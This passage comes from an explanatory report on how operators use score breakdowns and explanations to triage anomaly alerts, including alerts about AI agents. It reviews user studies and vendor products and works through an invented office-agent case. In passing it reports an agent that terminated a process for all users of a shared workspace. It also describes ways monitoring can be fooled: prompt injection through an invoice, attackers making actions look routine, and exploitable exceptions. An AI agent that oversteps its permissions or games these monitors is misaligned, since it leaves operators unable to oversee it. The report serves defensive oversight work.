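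Students judging census records may not behave like professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied three experienced fraud analysts and a model that an online retailer was already using. The analysts accepted or declined real past payments that the model was uncertain about. They first saw only the payment data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too.

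The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The team selected the payments so that half were fraudulent.

| Shown to the analysts | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment |
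|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score alone, the analysts were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points. Jesus and colleagues list this gain among their main findings but also report that it was not statistically significant. The size of the gain depends heavily on the 51% figure, which chance could easily move by several points with only 200 payments.

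The three methods often listed different features. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of the features they listed, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. Yet the analysts' accuracy differed by only about 3 points between the methods, which suggests that their decisions didn't depend much on which features they saw.

### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer, but changed the design to match the analysts' real work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments for each condition. They also added two placebo conditions, in which the explanation listed either features picked at random or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits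 of an internet address.

Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer:

loss = (0.8 × D + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

D is the value of the legitimate orders that the analysts declined, F is the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and L is the value of all legitimate orders. The 4 in the denominator represents the order plus the customer's future purchases, which the team estimated at three times the value of the order. Declining a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer $80, because it has a 50% chance of losing the $100 and a 10% chance of losing the $300 in future purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. The team partly guessed these figures after consulting the analysts.

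| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Declined | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 22.4% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 17.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 13.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 15.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 12.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
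| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The analysts were faster and more accurate with the score than with the data alone, although the score didn't significantly reduce the revenue lost. Adding a real explanation to the score did not significantly improve revenue, accuracy or the escalation rate, and it made the analysts slower. Placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

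The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, and about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations rather than quicker reading. Without the penalty, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation.

### Why the two fraud experiments disagree

The fraud rate alone can change which condition looks best. In the 2021 experiment, analysts were less accurate with an explanation than with the data alone. If they had made errors at the same rates on data with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with an explanation. An artificial fraud rate may also change the error rates, because analysts who expect 15% fraud will approve too many payments when half are fraudulent.

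Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. In the later experiment, analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy because they declined fewer good orders, but they also had the largest loss because they approved more fraudulent ones. The difference in loss was not statistically significant.

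Explanations could also have helped by settling analysts' doubts, which should have reduced escalations, but escalations didn't fall. Without the option to escalate, analysts would have to guess on the hardest payments, which would add noise to the results.

The placebos test whether an improvement comes from the explanation's content, because any list of reasons might prompt people to look at a case for longer. If the real explanations had helped, an experiment without placebos could not have ruled out the extra time as the cause.

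None of these changes fully explains why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. Chance is a plausible reason, as is practice, since the same analysts returned for the later experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues call the earlier improvement from explanations statistically significant, which contradicts what Jesus and colleagues report. This mistake makes the two experiments seem to disagree more than they do.

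The later experiment is more convincing, but it still had only three analysts, and they worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have hidden an effect. With 500 payments and a 15% fraud rate, each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. That drop was not statistically significant, but an operator who needs to avoid missing attacks can't conclude from it that explanations are harmless.

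### Different explanations for security alerts

Two recent experiments with security alerts had more encouraging results, but neither tested an alert with a breakdown against the same alert without one.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI system's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. One style, the counterfactual, showed what would change the recommendation, for example that the alert would have a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats.

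| Explanation style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The counterfactuals and the combined style both led to significantly better decisions than the confidence bar or the rationale alone. The confidence bar is the closest to a control because it shows a score without reasons. If the results hold up, reasons can help people judge security alerts, though counterfactuals require more effort.

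These results call for caution, partly because each accuracy figure comes from only 96 judgements. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report how often the AI system's recommendations were right. If they were usually right, a style that just persuaded people to follow them would also have raised accuracy.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that had learned from simulated analysts which information to show about an alert. Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

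With all the features on screen, participants were right 65% of the time and took 187 seconds per alert. With only the features that the assistant selected, accuracy rose to 87% and time fell to 142 seconds. Self-reported mental load hardly changed. When participants could switch between the selected features and the full list, accuracy fell back to 65% and time rose to 183 seconds.

The participants apparently had SHAP explanations in every condition, so the improvement came from showing fewer features, not from adding a breakdown. This suggests that a short breakdown may be more useful than a complete one, at least for beginners. The evidence that the full list does harm is weaker, because the condition with the switch always came last, when participants may have been tired.

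### Confidence, trust and over-reliance

People can feel more certain without making better decisions. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, they rated the information more highly, and the share of decisions they were sure of rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. They also lost the most money with LIME.

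Some of this confidence probably came from practice, since the ratings rose as the experiment went on. But the ratings fell again in the placebo conditions, so the analysts could evidently tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, even though they made no better decisions with the sensible ones.

Trust and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues found that with the selected features, accuracy was much higher but people trusted the explanations slightly less (4.95 on their scale, down from 5.23). In Rajhans's experiment, both rose. Rajhans calls the trust measure "trust calibration", but it appears to show how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted it more when it was right.

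Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, which for alerts usually means confirming a false positive. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, while several professionals hesitated to trust them. Weerts and colleagues found that students mentioned the confidence score more often than any other evidence except the features themselves. This concerned them because raw confidence scores often don't match real frequencies.

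Explanations can also make people too lenient. In the later fraud experiment, analysts declined 17% of payments when they saw only the score and 12% to 16% when they also saw real explanations. The green entries may have reassured them, although placebo explanations had a similar effect. In an alert about an agent, a line such as "action matches the task: −0.48" could also reassure a reviewer, even if an attacker had made the action look routine.

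Averages can hide over-reliance, so it helps to report results separately for correct and false alerts. In each condition of Singh and colleagues' experiment, one of the four alerts was a false positive. None of the 13 participants judged it correctly when shown all the features, and 7 did when shown only the selected ones. This is promising, since most alerts in practice are false, but it depends on a single alert in each condition.

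### Using a score with the wrong threshold

Even reviewers who understand a score can misuse it if they ignore what mistakes cost. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, study this problem in a simulation of a security operations centre (SOC). If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing it costs p × C_miss on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_false. The reviewer should therefore escalate when

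p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold for acting on an alert is a 1/11 chance of an attack, or about 9%. A reviewer who acts only when the chance is above 50% will miss far too many attacks.

Chowdhury and Tanvir used three fixed rules instead of human reviewers in their simulation, applying them to the outputs of two detectors on a public network dataset. They assumed an overconfident reviewer would escalate only at a score of 0.7 or more.

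| Rule | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at a raw score of 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Escalate at a raw score of 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Escalate at a calibrated probability of 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The low threshold reduces the total cost by more than 80% for both detectors. But lowering a threshold always catches more attacks and causes more false alarms, so the simulation mainly demonstrates the formula. The rule also escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55% because they are uncertain, but this has no effect because they are already above the 9% threshold.

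Chowdhury and Tanvir describe the rules as three "interfaces", but people who see a recommended threshold may not follow it. The pair plan to test this with 40 participants. Their work so far explains why a confidence score needs a threshold next to it, but it isn't evidence of how a display changes people's decisions.

### When explanations help in other tasks

Research on human-AI collaboration in general gives some reason to think breakdowns could help. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that AI assistance improved people's performance on average, and improved it more when the AI system gave an explanation. However, this comparison is between different experiments. Those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or more suitable tasks, so the explanations may not be the cause.

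*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the mixed results. It reanalyses earlier experiments to estimate how much useful information an explanation adds to what people can already work out themselves. Explanations reliably improved decisions when people tried to detect deception, but helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most people can do unaided.

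The fraud results fit this account. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model relied on the same clues as the analysts, who could already see all the payment data. If so, a breakdown would repeat what the analysts had already noticed. The beginners in the study by Singh and colleagues had much more to gain from guidance.

### Would the results hold for AI agents?

No published experiment appears to have compared how people judge alerts about AI agents with and without a breakdown. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, notes that research on human oversight has mostly concerned conventional AI and has only recently begun to cover agents.

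The closest experiment to this question is probably *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which is about web pages designed to manipulate their users. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of a web agent called Operator doing eight others. They could let a recording continue or skip it to show that they disagreed. The experiment tests whether people notice an agent's mistakes while watching it, not whether they can judge an alert afterwards.

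Breakdowns could be more useful for agent alerts than for fraud alerts. A fraud analyst can inspect a payment in about a minute, but an agent's log may contain hundreds of steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an agent can continue for many steps on a mistaken belief without showing users that anything is wrong. In one example, a coding agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the faulty check ended up in more than 170 apps without anyone noticing. A breakdown that pointed to the right step could greatly shorten a reviewer's search. It could also supply facts that are not in the session's log, for example that the agent had never emailed a particular address before.

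A misleading breakdown does more harm when the log is long, because a reviewer is less likely to check the rest of it. Fatigue could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, reports that software practitioners monitor an agent more or less closely depending on the perceived risk, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have, and how tired they are. Experiments with a dozen alerts are too short to show how people use breakdowns at the end of a shift.

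The main fraud and student experiments are also weak evidence about scores that are additive by design. They tested attributions for decision-tree models, often showing only the six largest contributions, so analysts could not add them up to check the score. With an additive score, they could. But if analysts do equally well with random features, exact numbers alone are unlikely to help.

The analysts' suggestions may be a better guide. In interviews after the later fraud experiment, they asked for explanations that they could easily check against the payment data, and for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. They also wanted the relevant details in one window so that they didn't have to scroll. An additive score with well-chosen signals can meet the first request by linking each line to the events behind it. Subtracting a line from the score also gives a counterfactual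 explanation, the style that worked well for Rajhans's participants.

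## How can an operator use a breakdown to triage an alert about an AI agent?

Triage means deciding which alerts to close, investigate or escalate, and in what order. Several companies sell products that show operators why an alert went off, but only some of these products give numbers that add up to the anomaly score. The companies' documents are a good guide to what the products display, but they are not evidence of how well the products work.

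### What deployed products show

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, explains its alerts in prose. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis. First, statistical and other lightweight models pick out unusual sessions. A deeper analysis of those sessions then produces a verdict with a written explanation, and a final layer can examine individual tool calls.

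Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The statistical layer flags the number and repetition of the calls, and a language model does the deeper analysis and classifies the activity as systematic scraping. The reviewer sees a severity of Critical, a 95% probability, an explanation and suggested fixes, such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

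The 95% score has no breakdown. Google Cloud's documented record for these findings contains one confidence score and references to the detectors and agent runs involved, but not how much each signal contributed to the score. The score is defined as the likelihood that the anomaly is real, not the likelihood of harm. A warehouse manager doing a full stock check could produce the same session.

SecureAuth's product opens each alert with a "Why flagged" panel, which contains a short explanation, the observed value, the usual value, the ratio between them and sometimes a ranking among peers. Each detector measures only one signal, so there are no contributions from different signals to add up. The severity label, however, combines several facts. A robust score of 25 is normally labeled high. The label rises to critical if the user is also the most extreme of at least 20 peers, but returns to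 high if the value is below that user's own past maximum.

Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, divides its anomaly scores by time instead of by behaviour. Elastic's *Anomaly score explanation* lists how improbable the latest value is, the values in the current and preceding 11 intervals, and the length and size of the anomaly. Elastic doesn't say that these factors sum to the score. Elastic lowers old scores when a bigger anomaly arrives, so a reviewer who reopens last month's alert may find a lower score than the one they acted on.

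### Points that accumulate

Risk-based alerting comes closer to an additive breakdown. Security teams use it mainly for people and computers, but it could work for an agent's account too. In Splunk's version, events too weak to deserve an alert add points to an entity, such as a user. The entity's score is the sum of these points, and one alert goes off when the score exceeds 100 within 24 hours.

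For example, an agent's account might get 30 points for a new recipient, 45 for an unusual file read and 30 for a run of refused calls. None of these would raise an alert alone, but together they total 105. An analyst can also give an event 0 points, which Splunk suggests to keep it on record as context without raising the score. Splunk can also multiply points, for example by 1.5 for a privileged user.

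Elastic's *Entity risk scoring* gives an example in which a user's alerts contribute 36.16 points and the user's importance to the organisation adds 16.95, for a total of 53.11. Elastic compresses the user's five alert scores of 70, 45, 21, 21 and 21, which total 178, into the 36.16 points, and the reviewer can't see how much each alert added.

The 16.95 points added for importance also depend on how many points the alerts contributed. They match a rule that doubles the odds, since 36.16% corresponds to odds of about 0.57 and 53.11% to about 1.13. Under that rule, the same importance would add only 8.9 points for a user whose alerts contributed 80.

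| Product | What the reviewer sees | Do the parts sum to the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Anomaly Detection | Severity, probability, written explanation, suggested fixes | No contributions |
| SecureAuth | Written explanation, observed and usual values, robust score | One signal per alert, so nothing to sum |
| Elastic anomaly score | Impact of the latest value, recent values, and length and size | Elastic doesn't say so |
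| Elastic entity risk score | Points for alerts and for importance | Yes, but not alert by alert |
| Splunk risk-based alerting | Points for each event | Yes, after any multipliers |

### Why the task decides most cases

In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published a review of 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in the company's own data. Reviewers confirmed 21, or about 3%. Another 2 were candidates, 26 needed more context, and 561 were authorised engineering and security work. Even if all 28 open cases were confirmed, the share would be only 8%.

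Much of the flagged activity was legitimate work that looked like an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences. Snowflake concludes that "mechanism and model confidence were poor substitutes for context". That seems right, because an approved security test and a real intrusion can produce the same refusals and the same sensitive reads, and so the same breakdown. They differ in who asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to.

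Snowflake warns against reading the figures as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The figures also leave out the bad sessions that the detector never flagged.

Snowflake later rewrote the post, replacing these figures with results from two other trials. In about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security, the detector at first found risky activity for every participant. Once it accounted for what they had permission to test, it raised no alerts. In about 12,000 sessions from engineers, it flagged three people. One case was real, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were ordinary development work that looked like network mapping.

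The trial with the security testers shows how far context can reduce false alerts. It is weaker evidence that the detector would still catch a tester who went beyond their permission, because Snowflake doesn't report any such session. A detector that ignored everything testers did would also have raised no alerts.

Ordinary network security has the same problem. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from a research centre by cause. Only 0.01% came from successful attacks and 27% from failed attempts. At least 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The team needed two of the centre's analysts to identify these, and could not explain another 24%.

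### Check the largest contributions

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for triaging agent alerts with a breakdown. Checking an alert against the log and the organisation's records is established practice in security centres. The advice below on correcting the score and recording misleading signals follows from how additive scores work but still needs testing.

The office agent's session from the earlier example scored 3.12 and had a 12% chance of being bad. A first-seen recipient contributed most to the score, and the session also had many tool calls, a sensitive read and several refusals. The details that follow are invented.

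The reviewer should first check whether the agent is still running, and pause it if its next step could do serious damage. The agent may have finished long before anyone reads the alert, because SecureAuth's detectors run about every 15 minutes and Google's analysis also happens outside the live session.

Next, the reviewer checks the largest contribution. The log shows that the agent emailed the company's ledger to an address at an accounting firm. The address is missing from the agent's baseline because the baseline restarted when the operator updated the agent last week. Older records show that the agent has written to the address every quarter, so the signal is wrong.

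The other contributions come from accurate measurements with innocent explanations. The agent made an unusually high number of tool calls because the ledger was long, and it got three refusals because someone had moved a folder. The recipient signal, however, measured the wrong thing, and this difference matters when the reviewer corrects the score.

An operator can also check for evidence that an attack should have left behind. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system in which one AI agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a judge decides. In one example, the proposing agent was 95% confident that seven logins to a mail account within three minutes were an attack. The challenger pointed out that the record contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. A mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern,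 and the alert was in fact harmless. One chosen example can't show how often such challenges are right, but a human reviewer can make the same check in a minute or two.

### Look for one event behind two contributions

The sensitive read and the new recipient appear on separate lines, but both belong to one action, sending the ledger to the accountants. In the earlier example they were worth 1.48 together, while their separate values add up to 2.00. A reviewer can't calculate the combined value from the log, so the designer has to supply it. If it's missing, the reviewer can fall back on counting only the larger contribution.

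Existing products already remove some duplicate alerts. SecureAuth drops an agent's alert if it exactly repeats the user's alert for the same hour. Splunk lets operators combine repeated alerts from the same search if the alerts share chosen fields and fall within a set period. Neither method would catch the overlap here, because the read and the email come from different signals at different steps. Linking each line of the breakdown to the steps that produced it would make such overlaps easier to spot.

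### Ask what the agent was told to do, and with whose permissions

The reviewer now looks for the instruction that led to the email. In this session, a finance manager asked the agent to send the quarter's ledger to the auditors, and the agent used the manager's permissions, which cover the ledger. If the instruction had come from an incoming invoice, the same email would be a sign of prompt injection. The reviewer therefore has to trace the instruction to its source rather than rely on the agent's summary of its task.

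The log may not show whose permissions the agent used. Snowflake's *Agent identity* explains that the company's audit records mark a session as an agent's only if the agent connects in certain supported ways. An agent that uses an employee's access token in another way could appear in the records as that employee, and the reviewer might ask them about activity they never saw.

There is some field evidence for checking context. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own security centre. The alerts concerned computers and networks, with no breakdown and no AI agents. The analysts classified 83% of the cases correctly, but only 31% of their decisions were both correct and properly explained. (Calling every case a false alarm would have been right 67% of the time.)

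The three best analysts compared several fields in the log and checked them against a database of each machine's purpose. One of the weakest finished in 18 of the 30 minutes, was highly confident, and didn't look at the detailed fields. A comparison of so few people is weak evidence that the method caused the difference, but it fits Snowflake's experience.

Many of the analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the database. An operator should therefore show the original request, the account and its permissions next to the breakdown, so reviewers don't have to search for them under time pressure.

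### Recompute the score

The recipient wasn't new, so the reviewer replaces both of the original lines in the score with +0.35, the value for a sensitive read with a known recipient in the earlier table of combinations.

| Part of the score | As displayed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First-seen recipient and sensitive read | +2.00 | +0.35 |
| Many tool calls | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Three or more refusals | +0.60 | +0.60 |
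| Action matches the task | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Total | 3.12 | 1.47 |
| Chance that the session is bad | 12% | 0.3% |

The tool calls and refusals stay in the score because they were measured correctly. If reviewers deleted every signal for which they could think of an innocent explanation, they could reduce almost any score to zero. Reviewers should instead treat these explanations as separate evidence, which they have to check and write down.

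This arithmetic works only for an additive score. With an opaque detector, the reviewer has to correct the input and run the detector again.

Deployed products offer rough versions of this step. Elastic recalculates its entity scores every hour and by default counts only alerts that are still open or acknowledged, so closing an alert removes its points. This is convenient when the reviewer is right to close the alert, but if it came from a real attack, the next stage of that attack starts from a lower score.

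Splunk lets analysts enter negative points when they close a finding, but an older Splunk page warns that this can leave an entity with a negative score. Suppose an analyst cancels 480 points with an entry of −480. If the time window includes the correction but not the original events, the entity's score is −480, and it would need more than 580 new points to cross a threshold of 100. Correcting the faulty event itself avoids this.

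### Weigh possible damage separately

A single score can hide whether a session is likely to be bad or could do a lot of damage. In Elastic's example, the user's importance raises the score from "low" to "moderate", although it adds no evidence that the user did anything wrong. A less important user with much more suspicious alerts could get the same score of 53.11. The reviewer would probably want to protect the important user's account while checking the weak suspicion, but investigate the other user's behaviour straight away.

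Keeping them separate also lets the operator work out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a full investigation costs $200 in staff time and would reliably show whether there was a theft. By the cost rule described earlier, a 12% chance of theft justifies the investigation if a missed theft would cost more than about $1,500. At a 0.3% chance, the theft would have to cost more than about $68,000.

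A leaked ledger could well cost that much, so the reviewer shouldn't close the alert on the corrected score alone. But the reviewer can reduce the doubt without a full investigation by calling the finance manager to ask whether she made the request. If she did, and the attachment contains only what she asked for, there is little left to investigate.

An action that the system blocked also deserves a proper look, because the agent or its user could try another route even if this attempt did no damage. One of the weaker analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues overlooked this, writing "action was prevented, it is OK". Snowflake's confirmed cases included blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

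### Close, investigate or escalate

The reviewer can close the alert if the log, the request and the permissions all support an innocent explanation. If any of that support is missing, the reviewer should investigate. The reviewer should escalate the alert if the agent acted outside its permission, if its instructions came from untrusted content, or if the possible damage is too great to accept the remaining doubt. A low score shouldn't override any of these findings. In the example, the manager confirms her request and the reviewer closes the alert.

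Snowflake requires a reason for every decision and doesn't let reviewers overwrite earlier entries. An operator using a breakdown should also record which signal misled the reviewer and how. Yang and colleagues' distinction between false positives and benign triggers is more useful here than a single "false positive" label, because the two need different repairs. In the example, the entry might mark the first-seen recipient signal "wrong, baseline restarted after update" and the tool-call signal "correct, long but authorised job".

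If the operator also uses reviewers' verdicts to adjust the weights, a verdict of just "harmless" would lower the weight of the recipient signal, even though the fault was in the baseline.

Dismissing an alert can also affect what reviewers see later. If a pattern recurs after a reviewer has dismissed its alert, SecureAuth's product updates that alert instead of creating a new one, and raises its severity if the new occurrence is worse. But the queue shows only open alerts by default, so a reviewer could miss the change unless they also check dismissed alerts. An operator should find out how their product handles this before dismissing anything likely to recur.

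### Group alerts by their leading signal

A faulty baseline is hard to recognise from one alert but may be obvious from fifty. The operator can group alerts by the signal with the largest contribution and compare the groups over time. In this invented example, the update to the office agent took place at the start of the second week:

| Leading signal | Alerts in week 1 | Alerts in week 2 | Signal mistaken in week 2 |
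|---|---|---|---|
| First-seen recipient | 9 | 41 | 33 |
| Many tool calls | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Refused calls | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The jump in the first row suggests a fault in the recipient signal, and the reviewers' notes confirm it. The operator can restore the old list of recipients and rescore all 41 alerts. Closing the whole group would be faster but would also remove the 8 alerts in which the recipient really was new.

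*Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) describes a real case from insider-threat monitoring, in which a user caused 265 alerts in one day but never more than two on any other day. All the alerts came from one policy, and all but one were about backing up the same presentation to the cloud. The policy was probably too sensitive, but a reviewer should first open the one alert about something else.

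Yang and colleagues found larger groups of alerts, with 2.7 million caused by security companies that the research centre had hired to test its defences and 2.6 million caused by logging failures. The address active on the most days, 573, belonged to a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. One entry in a shared register could have explained its alerts.

*Carbon Filter* (2024), a system for handling computer alerts, groups alerts by the command that triggered them. Because attackers can imitate legitimate commands, the system dismisses an alert only if all 28 of its security features are consistent with the group's baseline. If anyone finds a malicious alert in a group, the system stops dismissing that group's alerts and sends them on for scoring. An operator could treat agent alerts the same way, and dismiss one only if the smaller contributions to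 its anomaly score also look normal for its group.

A tool that groups alerts should also keep the individual events. At the research centre, the monitoring tool had combined repeated scanning alerts and left out which machines the attackers had scanned. Yang and colleagues had to recover those details from connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years.

### Repair the baseline before adding an exception

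Once a group turns out to be harmless, the quickest remedy is an exception that stops the signal from raising alerts in that situation. Exceptions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them no longer apply. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later.

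Many of the exceptions were also easy to exploit. A program without special privileges could satisfy 64% of those that depended on a file's path by choosing the right filename. An exception for any AI agent task with "audit" in its title would have the same weakness, since an attacker could write that title. An exception for the accounting firm's confirmed address would be harder to abuse, though an attacker who took over the firm's mailbox could still use it.

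The study covers a shared collection of rules, so individual organisations may clean up their own exceptions more often. Even so, it would be sensible to give each exception a reason, an owner and an expiry date. The operator in the example doesn't need an exception, because restoring the recipient list fixes the signal, which can still detect recipients who aren't on it.

An operator can also use the leading signal to choose who receives an alert. An alert led by an unusual number of tool calls might go to the team that runs the agent, while one led by a sensitive read followed by an email might go to the team that handles data leaks. This should save time when one signal contributes much more than the others. If the largest contributions are close, such as +1.30 and +1.00, a small change in the baseline could send the same session to a different team, so a general reviewer should see it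 first. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of routing on agent alerts.

### What the breakdown can't settle

A breakdown shows which signals raised the score, but not why the agent acted or what anyone intended. If an agent sends customer records to a stranger, the right response could be to question an employee, remove a malicious document or correct the agent's instructions, and the operator can't tell which from the signals' contributions. Snowflake says a finding is an input to an investigation, not a conclusion about a person's intent or misconduct.

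Reviewers should be especially careful when a breakdown happens to fit the first explanation they think of, because they may stop looking for others.

The breakdown also leaves out behaviour that no signal measures. If the office agent had changed the payment details in the ledger before sending it, none of the five signals would have recorded the change, and the corrected score would still have been 1.47. The alert would wrongly have looked harmless, which is why the reviewer in the example also had to check the attachment.

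Some attacks never produce an alert to triage. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with the centre's network alerts. Those alerts failed to detect 4 of them, which users, administrators or other tools discovered instead. An operator therefore needs a way for people to report an agent's suspicious behaviour even when its score is low, and should add a signal if those reports reveal something the score doesn't measure.
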